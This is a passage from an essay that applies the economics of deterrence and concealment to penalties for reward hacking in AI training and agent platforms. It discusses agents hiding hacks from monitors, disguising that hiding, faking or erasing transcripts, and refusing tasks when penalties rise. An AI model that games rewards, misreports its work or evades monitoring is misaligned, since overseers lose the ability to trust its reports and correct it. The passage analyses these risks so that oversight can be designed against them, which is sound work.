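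Hiding weakens a penalty's effect without necessarily reversing it. In Friehe and Miceli's model, a higher penalty can increase crime only if the enforcer responds by reducing its effort, which can happen when hiding makes enforcement less productive. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, also find that more punishment can lead to more crime. Langlais (2008), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, finds that tougher policies can reduce arrests while crime increases. An AI developer could easily mistake a drop in flags for a drop in hacking. If flags become rarer after it raises the penalty, the team might conclude that the hack has gone and move its reviewers to something else.

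Baha (2022), in *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud*, models the contest over time. A cyberattacker can pay to develop a technique that the defender cannot detect, and it works until the defender pays for a new detector. While attacks are detectable, the attacker's payoff from an attack of intensity a is

2√a − m·a·P

where m is the amount of monitoring and P is the punishment. The attacker does best by setting a at 1/(mP)², so doubling the punishment cuts detectable attacks by three-quarters. But it also halves the attacker's profit from them, which makes an undetectable technique more attractive. If the gain from becoming undetectable is small enough, nobody invests in hiding or in new detectors, and all attacks stay visible. Above a certain level of punishment, attacks become more intense on average.

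In Baha's formula, doubling the monitoring and halving the punishment leaves the attacker's immediate payoff unchanged, so Becker's approach would treat the two policies as equivalent. Baha prefers the one with more monitoring, because frequent detections show the defender whether its detector still works, and the attacker then invests less in hiding. After a long period without detections, the defender can't tell whether the attacks have stopped or become invisible. An escalating penalty does not rise in either case, because it rises only when the monitor catches something.

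Tabbach, in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, defends some avoidance because it burdens offenders and can therefore replace more expensive punishments such as prison. That argument has little force in AI training, where deducting points takes almost no resources and hidden hacks leave the trainer with less information.

### Open hacking, hidden hacking and honest work

A simple example shows what these ideas imply for an escalating penalty. Suppose that hacking gains an agent 1 and honest work earns 0.3 on average. The monitor catches open hacks 80% of the time. Hiding a hack costs 0.1 in effort and reduces the chance of detection to 10%. With a penalty of F, the average payoffs are:

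- honest work: 0.3
- open hacking: 1 − 0.8F
- hidden hacking: 0.9 − 0.1F

Once the penalty F exceeds about 0.14, the agent does better by hiding its hacking than by hacking openly. Honest work is better for the agent than hidden hacking only when F exceeds 6. If the agent had no way to hide, a penalty of just over 0.875 would be enough to make it honest.

A trainer who doesn't account for hiding might therefore set the penalty at 1. The agent would respond by hiding every hack, and detections would fall from 80 to 10 per 100 tasks. The agent would still be cheating on every task, but the penalty would appear to have removed seven-eighths of the cheating.

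Now suppose the penalty starts at 0.1 and doubles with each detection, and the agent considers only the current penalty. At 0.1 it hacks openly, and the monitor soon catches it. It then hides its hacks at 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. Each of these five levels lasts about ten hacks, because the monitor catches only one hidden hack in ten. After about fifty hidden hacks, the penalty reaches 6.4 and the agent becomes honest. A flat penalty of 6.4 would have made it honest from the start.

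The penalty climbs slowly because the agent hides its hacks. It rises only when a hack is detected, and at its lower levels it gives the agent a reason to avoid detection. This differs from Mungan's model, in which offenders get better at evasion through experience, whatever the penalty.

Escalation is still better than a flat penalty that is too low. With a flat penalty of 1, the agent would hide its hacks forever, whereas the doubling schedule eventually makes it stop. Escalation compares worst with a flat penalty that is high enough from the start, and it is most useful when the trainer doesn't know how high that is.

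### Foresight, better monitors and penalties for hiding

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Its last column gives the average number of hacks the agent commits under the doubling schedule before it becomes honest.

| Assumption | Agent hides when the penalty exceeds | Agent is honest when the penalty exceeds | Hacks before honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.14 | 6 | About 1 open, 50 hidden |
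| Agent looks ahead | 0 | 6 | 60 hidden |
| Monitor catches 50% of hidden hacks | 0.33 | 1.2 | 2 or 3 open, 4 hidden |
| Monitor catches 70% of hidden hacks | Never hides | 0.875 | 5 open |
| A detected hidden hack always costs 6.1 | Never hides | 0.875 | 5 open |

Foresight makes the concealment problem worse. Polinsky and Shavell argued for rising penalties on the ground that a person with a clean record has more to lose. This agent also stands to lose the low penalties at the start of the schedule, but it can protect them by hiding its hacks. If it is patient and has many tasks ahead, it can try to get as many hacks as possible from each penalty level before detection moves it to the next. On average, it gets little more than one hack per level if it hacks openly and ten if it hides. It therefore hides even its first hack, when the penalty is only 0.1.

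The agent doesn't become honest any sooner, because a long record does it no harm once it works honestly. Removal, by contrast, also takes away the income from honest work. Suppose the next detection leads to removal and carries no other penalty. A forward-looking agent with twelve or more tasks left then works honestly, because a 10% risk of losing all future earnings outweighs the extra 0.6 from a hidden hack. In its last eleven tasks, it has too little left to lose and goes back to hacking. If the platform gives two free warnings first, an agent with many tasks left will use them up, which takes about twenty hidden hacks.

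A better monitor helps much more than foresight. If the monitor catches half of all hidden hacks, a penalty of 1.2 is enough to make the model honest, and the number of hidden hacks before the penalty reaches that level falls from about fifty to four. Above a detection rate of about 69%, hiding is never the model's best choice. Escalation then leads to about five open hacks, most of which the monitor detects.

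Penalising concealment can achieve the same result. If the penalty for any detected hidden hack is 6.1, regardless of the agent's record, hiding a hack earns less than honest work. The penalty for open hacks can then start low and rise without leading the agent to conceal them. This is marginal deterrence again, with an open hack as the lesser offence. It requires a monitor that can tell a concealed hack from an open one. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, doubts that penalties for concealment work well.

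Sanchirico objects that a penalty for covering up an offence also gives the offender a reason to cover up the cover-up. The rapper Lil' Kim lied to a grand jury about a shooting, and then, on trial for perjury, lied to the jury about having lied. In the example above, suppose the agent can disguise its hiding, which lowers its payoff by another 0.1 but reduces the chance of detection to 2%. Even with a penalty of 6.1, its expected payoff is about 0.68, more than twice that of honest work. The trainer would have to raise the penalty for this deeper concealment above 25, which would make a further layer of disguise worthwhile.

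In theory, each layer of concealment should carry a heavier penalty than the one before, but investigators can rarely tell the layers apart. Sanchirico found that the law instead added a lighter penalty for the second layer. Under the US federal guidelines of the time, a first-time offender typically got about eighteen months in prison for obstructing justice and only about six more for obstructing the obstruction case.

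Sanchirico recommends making concealment less productive instead, so that each unit of effort reduces the chance of detection by less. Investigators can do this by questioning suspects without letting them consult notes, or by giving accomplices a reason to keep copies of documents that others destroy. Making concealment harder may not be enough, since offenders might just try harder. *Controlling Avoidance*, by Tabbach and Nussim, compares punishing avoidance afterwards with regulating it in advance, and finds that advance regulation, where feasible, reduces the incentive to avoid detection. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a log that it can't edit. The agents in the July 2026 incident looked for ways to fake or erase their transcripts, so this precaution seems worth taking before anyone raises a penalty.

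### Over-deterrence

The main argument against starting with a very large penalty is that monitors also flag honest work. With a perfect monitor, a trainer could start with one.

In the standard theory, a penalty over-deters when it stops someone whose benefit from an act exceeds the harm. Since the gain from a hack doesn't count as a benefit, the definition for reward hacking has to cover innocent acts that the monitor mistakes for hacks. Let u be the advantage of a useful, harmless act over the agent's next-best option, and let e be the chance that the monitor wrongly flags it. The penalty over-deters if

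e·(F_n + D_n) > u

where F_n is the current penalty and D_n is the future loss from having one more entry on the record. Under a flat penalty, D_n is zero. Under an escalating penalty, an agent that looks ahead counts both terms, so a false accusation can discourage it even while the current penalty is small.

Penalties are most likely to deter the legitimate acts that look most like hacks. Suppose a test file contains a real bug, fixing it earns an extra 0.2 in reward, and the monitor mistakes such fixes for tampering 20% of the time. Any flat penalty above 1 will stop the agent from fixing the bug.

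False accusations also weaken deterrence. Stigler observes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, since obeying the law no longer fully protects them. Sanchirico similarly notes that deterrence depends on the difference between the penalties that the guilty and the innocent expect. If the monitor in the original example wrongly flags 5% of honest work, an agent that hides its hacking is only 5 percentage points more likely to be flagged than an honest one, and the penalty needed for honesty doubles from 6 to 12. If the monitor flags 10% of honest work, both are equally likely to be flagged, so no penalty is large enough.

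Even a penalty of 12 makes honest work the agent's best choice only if the agent has to attempt the task. Suppose it can decline, earning nothing and avoiding any risk of a flag. Honest work then has a negative average payoff once the penalty exceeds 6, while hidden hacking has a positive one until the penalty reaches 9, so no penalty makes honest work the best choice. Under the doubling schedule, the agent would hide about sixty hacks and then refuse every task.

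A monitor that catches half of all hidden hacks, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, creates a range of effective penalties. Honest work is better than both hacking and refusing when the penalty is between about 1.3 and 6. A flat penalty of 1.6 stays within this range because it doesn't grow with each repeat.

The doubling schedule also reaches 1.6, after six or seven hacks, and the agent becomes honest. But false alarms keep adding to its record. After about twenty honest tasks the penalty rises to 3.2, and after another twenty it reaches 6.4, at which point the agent does better by refusing to work. Refusing stops its record from growing but doesn't shorten it, so the agent never returns to work. The trainer could prevent this by capping the penalty at 3.2, or by letting old entries expire before false alarms accumulate.

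## Data on sentencing and enforcement

Crime may fall after a penalty rises because the threat of the penalty deters people, or because more offenders are in prison, which criminologists call incapacitation, a form of containment. Long sentences for repeat offenders can have both effects. A deduction in training doesn't confine a model, so a fall in crime caused by incapacitation is no evidence that larger deductions would reduce reward hacking. It is better evidence about the effect of removing deployed agents from a platform.

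Researchers can separate deterrence from incapacitation by following people after their release, when prison no longer keeps them from committing crimes. They can also use timing, because deterrence may begin as soon as people hear about a new law, but the added confinement prevents crimes only after the old, shorter sentence would have ended.

### California's three-strikes law

California's three-strikes law took effect in March 1994. It counts convictions for serious or violent felonies, from murder and rape to home burglary, as strikes. A person with one strike gets twice the normal sentence for any new felony. A person with two strikes faced at least 25 years to life for any new felony, even theft, until voters narrowed that rule in 2012. By 2000 the state had sentenced more than 40,000 people under the law, while no other state had reached 1,000, according to figures cited in *I'd rather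 be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008).

Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, compared people who had twice stood trial for a strikeable offence. Some had two strikes, while others had only one because one of their trials ended in a conviction for a lesser offence. Trial outcomes depend partly on luck, so the groups should otherwise be fairly similar. After release, people with two strikes were arrested for felonies at a rate 17 to 20% lower than people with one. Everyone in the comparison was free, so this is an estimate of deterrence alone.

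People with one strike faced a doubled sentence for their next felony, and people with two faced 25 years to life. That difference reduced arrests by about a fifth, a modest effect given the size of the threat. Helland and Tabarrok estimated that each crime deterred cost about $148,000 in prison spending, and argued that spending the money on police would prevent more crime.

Iyengar doubts that the groups are as similar as they look, because people convicted of two strikeable offences may be more committed criminals than people convicted of one. Helland and Tabarrok checked for this in states without such a law and found little difference, but California's law may have changed who got convicted. The share of cases that juries decided rose by almost 10% after it passed, since defendants who faced a very long sentence either way had less reason to plead guilty. Prosecutors also applied the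 law unevenly. Kern County was over 13 times more likely than San Francisco to send an arrested person to state prison with a strike enhancement.

The rise in jury trials is relevant to escalating penalties because contesting a charge, though legal and not a form of concealment, is another way of putting effort into avoiding the penalty instead of the offence. A platform that lets operators appeal against flags should expect more appeals as the penalty for the next flag grows.

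### Does a third strike make crime more violent?

Iyengar instead compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order. On Iyengar's reading of the law, burglary is a "triggering" offence, and every felony after it counts as a strike. Someone who committed a theft and then a burglary therefore has one strike, while someone who committed them in the reverse order has two. Because their records contain the same crimes, any fixed difference between them should also appear before 1994, and Iyengar subtracted it.

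The data cover people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego from 1990 to 1999. Iyengar measured whether they committed another crime within two years of release, which again limits the result mostly to deterrence. The probability of reoffending fell by 9 percentage points (roughly 20%) for people eligible for a second strike and by 14 points (28%) for those eligible for a third. These figures imply that about half of each group would have reoffended without the law.

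Those who did reoffend committed more serious crimes. Among people eligible for a third strike, the probability that a new crime was violent rose by 9 percentage points. Robbery and rape became more common, and burglary and theft less so. The theory of marginal deterrence predicts this shift, because a third strike carried much the same sentence for burglary as for robbery. A second strike doubled every sentence, which kept a gap between minor and serious crimes, and the shift towards violence was smaller, at about 4 percentage points. Murder did not increase, and Iyengar attributes this to the fact that premeditated murder could still bring the death penalty.

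Violent crime can fall even when it makes up a larger share of all crime. Suppose that without the law, 50 of 100 people would have reoffended, 30% of them violently, for a total of 15 violent offenders. If 36 now reoffend, 39% of them violently, the total falls to about 14. Iyengar's statewide totals show the same pattern. Lower participation in crime prevented about 74,000 violent crimes a year, while the shift in severity added 21,000, for a net drop of 53,000. If a developer raises the penalty for repeated hacks, grave hacks could similarly make up more of the remaining cheating while their number falls, so the developer would need to track both their share and their number.

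The shift could also have happened without anyone switching to worse crimes, if the law mainly deterred burglars and thieves and so left violent offenders as a larger share of those who remained. Iyengar accepts that there is no systematic way to rule this out, but offers some evidence for switching. Rapes accompanied by charges of burglary or theft became more common relative to other rapes, which suggests that some burglars became more willing to use violence during a break-in.

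People without any strikes also became less likely to commit a triggering offence, although the law did not change their current sentences. The probability fell by 8 percentage points, or 12%. If the law caused this, people were avoiding a first strike because it could lengthen later sentences. Polinsky and Shavell's argument for harsher treatment of repeat offenders relies on that kind of foresight.

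Under California's three-strikes law, the share of reoffenders who committed their new crimes outside the state rose by 6 percentage points for people eligible for a second strike and 8.5 points for people eligible for a third. Iyengar estimates that the law pushed about 50,000 crimes a year into other states, mostly Nevada and Arizona. The equivalent for agents would be an operator moving an agent with a bad record to a platform that penalises it less.

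Iyengar's design has a serious problem, however. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, describe the California rule differently. Any felony can be the last strike, but the earlier ones must be serious or violent. The statute supports their description, and an ordinary theft is neither serious nor violent. Both people in the example therefore have one strike, whichever crime came first, and both face a doubled sentence. It is then unclear why the order of their crimes should have affected how they responded to the law. Perhaps some of them misunderstood it, or other changes after 1994 affected the two groups differently.

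A survey cited by Marvell and Moody also casts doubt on the migration result. Iyengar considers Nevada attractive to California's repeat offenders because it rarely used its own three-strikes law, but the survey found that Nevada had sentenced 112 people per million residents under that law, not far below California's 142. Helland and Tabarrok's estimate of deterrence is therefore more reliable than Iyengar's. The shift towards violence fits the theory, but Iyengar's data support it only weakly.

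### Homicides and the killing of witnesses

One disturbing claim about three-strikes laws is that they may lead robbers to kill their victims to avoid being identified. A robber with two strikes already expects to spend decades in prison if caught. The penalty for murder isn't much higher, and without a witness the robber may not be punished at all.

Marvell and Moody tested whether three-strikes laws affect homicide, using rates from all 50 states from 1970 to 1998. Twenty-four states passed or strengthened such laws between 1993 and 1995. Homicides in those states fell 11.5% from the two years before the laws to the two years after, compared with 19 to 26% in the other states. After adjusting for age, income, unemployment, prison population and other factors, they estimate that the laws raised homicides by 10 to 12% in the short run and by 23 to 29% in the long run.

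Very few criminals would have to behave this way to produce such an increase. There are about six homicides for every thousand other violent crimes. If one more robbery or assault in a thousand ended in a killing, homicides would rise by about 17%. Even rare concealment can do a lot of harm when hiding an offence is much worse than the offence itself. An AI agent, for example, might delete a shared log to hide one faked test.

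But the pattern across states doesn't fit this explanation well. If fear of a third strike leads to killings, the increase should be largest where people have the most reason to fear one. California had the harshest law and used it most, yet its estimates were a 3% increase in one version of the analysis and a 3% decrease in the other. Georgia had the next harshest law, and its estimated increases were 0% and 10%. Most of the other states hardly used their laws. Marvell and Moody suggest that harsh laws may also have prevented some killings, by deterring or confining criminals, and that this offset the increase. But they found almost no evidence of deterrence or incapacitation when they looked at other crimes.

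The study tested for deterrence by checking whether crime fell as soon as a law took effect, and for incapacitation by checking whether it then kept falling each year as longer sentences began to matter. Rape, robbery, assault, burglary, larceny and car theft showed no clear drop of either kind, and prison populations barely grew. The data end in 1998, which may be too early to detect incapacitation, since people convicted of a third violent felony would usually have been in prison for several years even without the law.

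Other differences between the states could account for some of the rise in homicides. From 1990 to 1993, before most of the laws existed, homicides rose by 4.4% in the states that would pass them and fell by 2% in the rest. Marvell and Moody still estimate an increase after adjusting for separate trends in each state. New York had no such law, and its homicides fell by 62% between 1993 and 1998. Leaving out New York reduces the estimated short-run effect to 7 or 8%.

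The data also don't record whether the extra victims were witnesses to another crime. Marvell and Moody propose concealment as an explanation for a rise in the total, but they don't observe it directly. The study gives trainers a reason to watch for rare, extreme forms of hiding after they raise a penalty, but it doesn't establish that escalation causes such hiding.

### Drivers and pardoned prisoners

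State laws differ in many ways at once, so comparing states is an imprecise way to measure a penalty's effect. Some penalties change sharply at an arbitrary cutoff, which allows a more precise comparison because people just above and just below it are otherwise nearly identical.

Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, used drunk-driving stops in Washington State to compare drivers just above and just below two blood alcohol thresholds. The legal limit is 0.08, and penalties increase at 0.15. Drivers just above 0.08 were up to 2 percentage points (17%) less likely to drive drunk again than drivers just below it. Being just above 0.15 reduced repeat offending by about another percentage point (9%).

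Larger penalties therefore reduced repeat offending, but the penalties in this comparison depend mainly on how drunk the driver was. At the lower threshold, they also include a first entry on the driver's record, which raises the penalty for the next conviction. Hansen's estimate combines the effect of being punished with the effect of expecting a heavier punishment next time. It may also include some incapacitation, since people drive less when courts suspend their licences.

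*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2022) separates the effect of getting a penalty from the effect of getting a larger one. It used speed-camera records to follow over a million cars in the Czech Republic. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of reoffending by 70%, and the effect lasted at least two years. A higher fine had only a small additional effect, estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero. Nobody lost the ability to drive, so the drop was due to deterrence. The drivers seem to have learned from the ticket that the cameras worked.

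This suggests that people who oversee AI agents should make sure every detected hack has some consequence before worrying about how quickly the consequences should grow. The comparison with training is looser, because a driver can generalise from a single ticket to all future trips, while a model's policy changes only as much as the training update changes it, which depends partly on the size of the deduction.

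A collective pardon in Italy came closer to an escalating penalty. In 2006 parliament released prisoners who had less than three years left to serve, but anyone who committed another crime within five years had to serve the remaining time on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could leave prison on the same day and face very different amounts of extra time for a new crime, because one had started the sentence earlier.

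Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, found that each additional month left to serve on a sentence reduced the probability of reoffending by 1.3% over the next seven months. They calculate that a 10% increase in the expected sentence would reduce reoffending by about 7.4%. Everyone they studied was free, so incapacitation played no part in the reduction. However, a person with an extra month left to serve had also spent a month less in prison, and the data cannot fully separate the two effects. If prison itself makes people more likely to offend, the threat of a longer sentence explains less of the reduction.

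This is probably the best evidence that people respond to a penalty that depends on their own record. The former prisoners knew exactly how much time they would have to serve, and each had a personal reason to remember it. A deployed agent could be in a similar position if the platform shows it the penalty for its next violation.

### Repeat polluters

The strongest case for escalation comes from air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency and state agencies classify each industrial plant as compliant, a regular violator or, if its violations are especially serious or repeated, a high-priority violator. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates what would happen if regulators fined all violators equally.

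In 2011, a valve that should have been open was closed during maintenance at a large oil refinery in Texas. Pressure built up, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other chemicals. Regulators designated the refinery a high-priority violator. The next year, they fined it twice as much for a minor release as they had for similar ones earlier. Heavier fines and closer scrutiny continued until the refinery had made two investments in controlling and monitoring its pollution, and it returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

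Blundell and colleagues analysed records on 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. The table gives averages for each quarter, and its figures for inspections and fines come from an earlier version of the paper.

| Status | Chance of inspection | Average fine | Chance of a major investment in pollution control |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
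| High-priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

The average fine for high-priority violators is about 13 times the average for regular violators, although their pollution does only 1.7 times as much damage. A plant stays in the high-priority category unless it invests, in which case it has a 49% chance of being back in compliance by the end of the next quarter and a 26% chance of becoming a regular violator. This is a better design than a permanent count of offences because a plant can leave the category by fixing the problem. A platform could copy it by lowering an agent's penalty level once its operator has fixed the cause of a hack and passed a new test.

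These averages can't show that escalation works, since the worst plants may both pollute more and attract heavier fines. Blundell and colleagues instead modeled each plant as weighing the cost of investing against the inspections, fines and other burdens of not investing, and estimated these costs from plants' actual decisions. For the largest group, 44% of plants, a major investment is as costly as a $450,000 fine. They then simulated how the same plants would respond to different fines.

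| Simulated policy | High-priority violators | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Equal fines for all violators, same total fines | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Equal fines for all violators, same pollution damage | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Fines for high-priority violators doubled | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48 million |

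If fines were equal rather than escalating and their total stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. Keeping damage at its current level with equal fines would require total fines to rise by 519%. The first figure comes from the only direct comparison between an escalating schedule and a flat one with the same total in the evidence on human enforcement discussed here.

The difference is so large partly because the total collected in fines is held fixed. Regulators would collect $320 per plant in both cases, but under equal fines a third of all plants would be in violation, so each violating plant would pay only about $960 a quarter. High-priority violators currently pay over $8,000. A $960 fine gives a plant little reason to make an investment as costly as a $450,000 fine. More plants then stay in violation, which reduces the fine per violator further. A flat fine can keep pollution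 constant, but it has to be about $36,000 a quarter for each violating plant.

The escalating schedule needs less in fines because it mostly charges plants that have had a chance to repair the problem and haven't. Suppose a violation happens by accident, a repair costs 5, and the fine is 6 for each quarter the violation remains. The plant pays 6 in the first quarter, before it can make the repair, and then makes it to avoid paying again. A schedule that charges 0 in the first quarter and 6 in the next leads to the same repair, and the regulator collects nothing. Escalation also sorts plants by repair cost, because those that can repair cheaply do so while fines are low and the rest wait until fines rise.

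That advantage is much weaker in training because the penalty itself changes the policy. A low penalty for the first hack only delays correcting the behavior. In the plant model, violations also happen by chance and the plant decides only whether to fix them, so the model can't be used to test whether a lenient first fine encourages plants to commit a first violation. This limitation matters because reward hacking is usually more like a choice than an accident, or at least like a habit that rewards strengthen.

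The case for escalation also depends on fines causing problems for whoever imposes them. The EPA faces legal caps and political pressure, and it would lose support if it drove plants out of business over small infractions. Blundell and colleagues simulate what would happen if it could ignore these constraints and charge each violator for the full damage from its extra pollution. The average fine would be 173 times higher than it is now, at $55,240 per plant per quarter, and pollution damage would fall by 13.7%. The existing schedule therefore allows too much pollution if imposing fines causes the regulator no problems. A trainer is close to that position because its deductions cause it almost no problems, while a platform that would lose customers by imposing ruinous penalties is more like the EPA.

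Doubling the fines for high-priority violators would increase total fines by 13% and reduce pollution damage by only 3.3%. Most of the benefit of escalating fines comes from having a heavier penalty for plants that don't fix their violations, and beyond some point, raising that penalty further achieves little.

The size of the benefit also depends on how much plants differ. In the earlier version, Blundell and colleagues ran a simpler model in which every plant has the same average costs. In that model, switching to equal fines with the same total raised damage by about 21%, from $1.54 million to $1.87 million. The model with different costs fits the data better, particularly the tendency of some plants to invest several times in a row. But its estimate of damage under equal fines, $4.04 million, is imprecise, with a standard error of $1.19 million. An escalating penalty may therefore be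 more useful for a marketplace of agents from many operators than for a single policy in training.

None of the estimated benefit comes from incapacitation, because regulators didn't close the plants and the model excludes shutdowns in response to fines. The flat policies remove the escalation of fines and also the other harms of high-priority status, such as damage to a plant's reputation. They keep the higher inspection rates for violators, so the study doesn't measure how much those inspections contribute. A record that leads to more frequent checks raises the certainty of punishment as well as its severity. It takes little extra compute for a platform to run its monitor more often on agents with past violations.

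Blundell and colleagues could not study concealment because their model assumes that a plant and its regulator discover each violation at the same time. They lack detailed measurements for most plants, so they estimate pollution damage from averages for each type of plant, based on a national inventory published every three years. If heavier fines led some plants to falsify their reports, the simulation would count those plants as clean.

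## Experiments on people and animals

In data on real penalties, the effect of a penalty schedule is hard to separate from differences between the offenders who face it. Experiments can separate the two by assigning schedules at random. Few experiments have done this for penalties that grow with repetition, and the best-known trials changed several other things at the same time.

### Rising and falling fines in laboratory games

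*Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model* (Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues, 2017) reports the most direct test. In each of two stages, participants chose whether to take an action that could lead to a fine. The fine for a second detected offence was higher than the first under some schedules and lower under others. Falling fines deterred more, as Emons, one of the experimenters, had predicted.

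This is because people who offend undetected still face the first fine the next time they offend. If the chance of detection is 25% and everyone offends in both stages, seven out of eight offences would draw that fine if detected, so a schedule that starts low is lenient towards most offences.

Participants offended less after a conviction, even though the conviction didn't change their chance of being caught again. The Czech drivers also slowed down after a speeding ticket, but they may have learned something about the cameras. Anderson and colleagues also found signs that participants considered later fines as well as the current one. Rising fines thus did worse even among people who looked ahead, as Polinsky and Shavell's argument for rising fines requires offenders to do. But the experiment had only two stages, so participants had little future to consider.

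Good behaviour can also repair a record. The economist Winston Harrington proposed such a system in 1988 to explain why firms often obey regulations despite rare inspections. The regulator divides firms into two groups, one with few inspections and low fines and one with more inspections or higher fines. Firms caught breaking the rules move to the strict group, and can move back if they are later found complying.

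Suppose compliance costs 5 per round and the fine is 10 in both groups, with a 20% chance of inspection in the lenient group and 40% in the strict one. The expected fine is then 2 or 4, so a firm that considers only the current round never complies. A patient firm does best by violating in the lenient group and complying in the strict group, because passing an inspection in the strict group moves it back to the lenient one. It spends a third of its time in the strict group, so it complies a third of the time even though the expected fine is always less than the cost of compliance, but it violates whenever it has a clean record.

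*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) put people in a game based on this model. Their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and a model in which people make calculation mistakes explained the difference. If a platform designs its penalties for agents that calculate perfectly, compliance could likewise change less sharply than expected.

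### Graduated sanctions for shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the best-known case for starting with small penalties. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had managed fisheries, forests, pastures or irrigation water for generations with others that had failed. In the successful communities, people who broke a rule usually faced a small penalty at first, and a larger one if the offence was serious or repeated. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone gathering from the common land out of season might settle the matter for some sake, but the village could ostracise people who persisted.

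Ostrom's argument is mainly about people who generally obey the rules as long as they believe that most others do too. If one of them breaks a rule by mistake or because of a bad harvest, a small fine reminds that person of the rule and shows everyone else that the monitoring works. A ruinous fine may cause resentment and make the person less willing to cooperate. Heavy penalties are for the few who keep breaking the rules after being reminded.

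Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) used a laboratory game about a shared resource to compare graduated sanctions, which depended on a participant's history of offences, with strict sanctions (*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*). Each participant in such a game gains by taking more, but the resource runs down if everyone does so. Graduated sanctions worked better in the long term. The evidence that groups do better when they choose their own sanctions was weaker.

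This seems to contradict the fine experiment, but the games differ. In the two-stage game, each person faces a fixed schedule. In the resource game, participants sanction one another and have to keep cooperating afterwards, so a harsh response to one lapse could damage cooperation as well as the offender's payoff. A policy in training has no such relationship with its trainer, but operators who share a marketplace do have one with each other, and some would leave if the platform punished an honest mistake severely.

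In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor and Farjam studied the historical rules of European commons and found that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom had suggested. Commoners used them mainly against immediate threats to the resource, and communities that could govern themselves used fewer sanctions of any kind. But in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (2024), Zosh, Pape and colleagues found that a computational planner setting rules for simulated learning agents arrived at graduated sanctions. Such sanctions therefore need not depend on a human feeling that first offenders deserve mercy.

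### Hawaii's probation experiment

People on probation serve their sentence in the community, on conditions such as staying off drugs and meeting a probation officer. In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, noticed that officers often asked for a probationer to go to prison only after many violations. The officers had mostly responded to earlier violations with warnings, because they didn't have time to report every one. Probationers had learned that a final warning was usually followed by another warning.

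Under the old system, penalties escalated steeply, from nothing for the first several offences to possibly years in prison. Alm's replacement, HOPE, punished the first violation and escalated much more gently. A judge warned probationers in open court that every violation would lead to jail. They then phoned a hotline each morning to find out whether they had a drug test that day. Anyone who failed went to jail immediately, usually for a few days, and for longer after repeated violations. People who kept failing could be sent to residential drug treatment.

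*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) evaluated the HOPE pilot. Before the pilot, 53% of the HOPE group's drug tests were positive. The share fell to 9% in the first three months and 4% over six months. In a comparison group on ordinary probation, it went from 22% to 33% and then 19%. Officers had picked people for HOPE partly because they had recently failed tests, so some of them would probably have improved anyway. But a later randomized trial also found large effects.

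The pilot offers some evidence on how severe the first penalty should be. One judge's jail sentences averaged six weeks and were especially long for first violations, while the other judges' sentences averaged one week. The harsher judge's probationers didn't violate less often. The sentences were not randomly assigned, but the other judges found the result convincing enough to shorten and standardise their own.

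Hawken and Kleiman's counts also give rough evidence on whether growing penalties deter more. About 40% of HOPE probationers had a positive drug test in the first year. Half of those had a second, and half of those with a second had a third. If each longer jail term deterred more than the last, the chance of another violation should fall at each step, but it stayed at about one half. The longer terms may still have had an effect, because two other things also influenced that chance. The people left at each step were those most inclined to use drugs, which raised it, and they had less of the year left in which to fail again, which lowered it.

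Longer penalties also make it harder to punish violations consistently. An officer needed about four hours to prepare a request to send someone to prison, but only a few minutes to report one violation for a short jail stay. Reward deductions in training avoid this problem, but the appeals that heavier penalties provoke could lead a platform to overlook violations it would otherwise penalise.

### The replications

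By 2015 programmes like HOPE had started in 28 US states. The federal government funded a trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, which Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018) report in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*. Between 2012 and 2014 they randomly assigned 1,504 people to HOPE or ordinary probation. The counties followed the HOPE model closely and sanctioned over 90% of violations, although only one of the four regularly held hearings within three days.

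| Outcome under HOPE, compared with ordinary probation | Hawaii's randomised trial, after one year | Four-county trial |
|---|---|---|
| Missed probation appointments | 14 percentage points lower | 14 points lower |
| Positive drug tests | 33 points lower | 14 to 19 points lower |
| New arrests | 26 points lower | 4 points lower, not statistically significant |
| Probation revoked | 8 points lower | 3 points higher, not statistically significant |

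In the four counties combined, HOPE probationers missed fewer appointments and used drugs less than the comparison group, but they were arrested about as often. The drop in missed appointments came mainly from Oregon, where 20% of the HOPE group had a violation for missing one, compared with 68% of the comparison group. The difference wasn't significant in the other three counties. HOPE probationers also spent an average of 47 days in jail, compared with 33 for the comparison group. In the Hawaii pilot, HOPE hadn't increased jail time, because violations fell enough to offset the extra stays.

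The drug results in the table come from saliva tests that the researchers offered during interviews. Official records would have given the opposite impression, because 60% of the HOPE group had at least one recorded violation for drug use, compared with 34% of the others. HOPE probationers took over five times as many official tests, so they had far more chances to fail one. An AI developer who improves a monitor while raising penalties would have the same problem, and could address it with a separate check that doesn't affect the penalty. The saliva results are still uncertain, since fewer than 200 people took the test at each interview.

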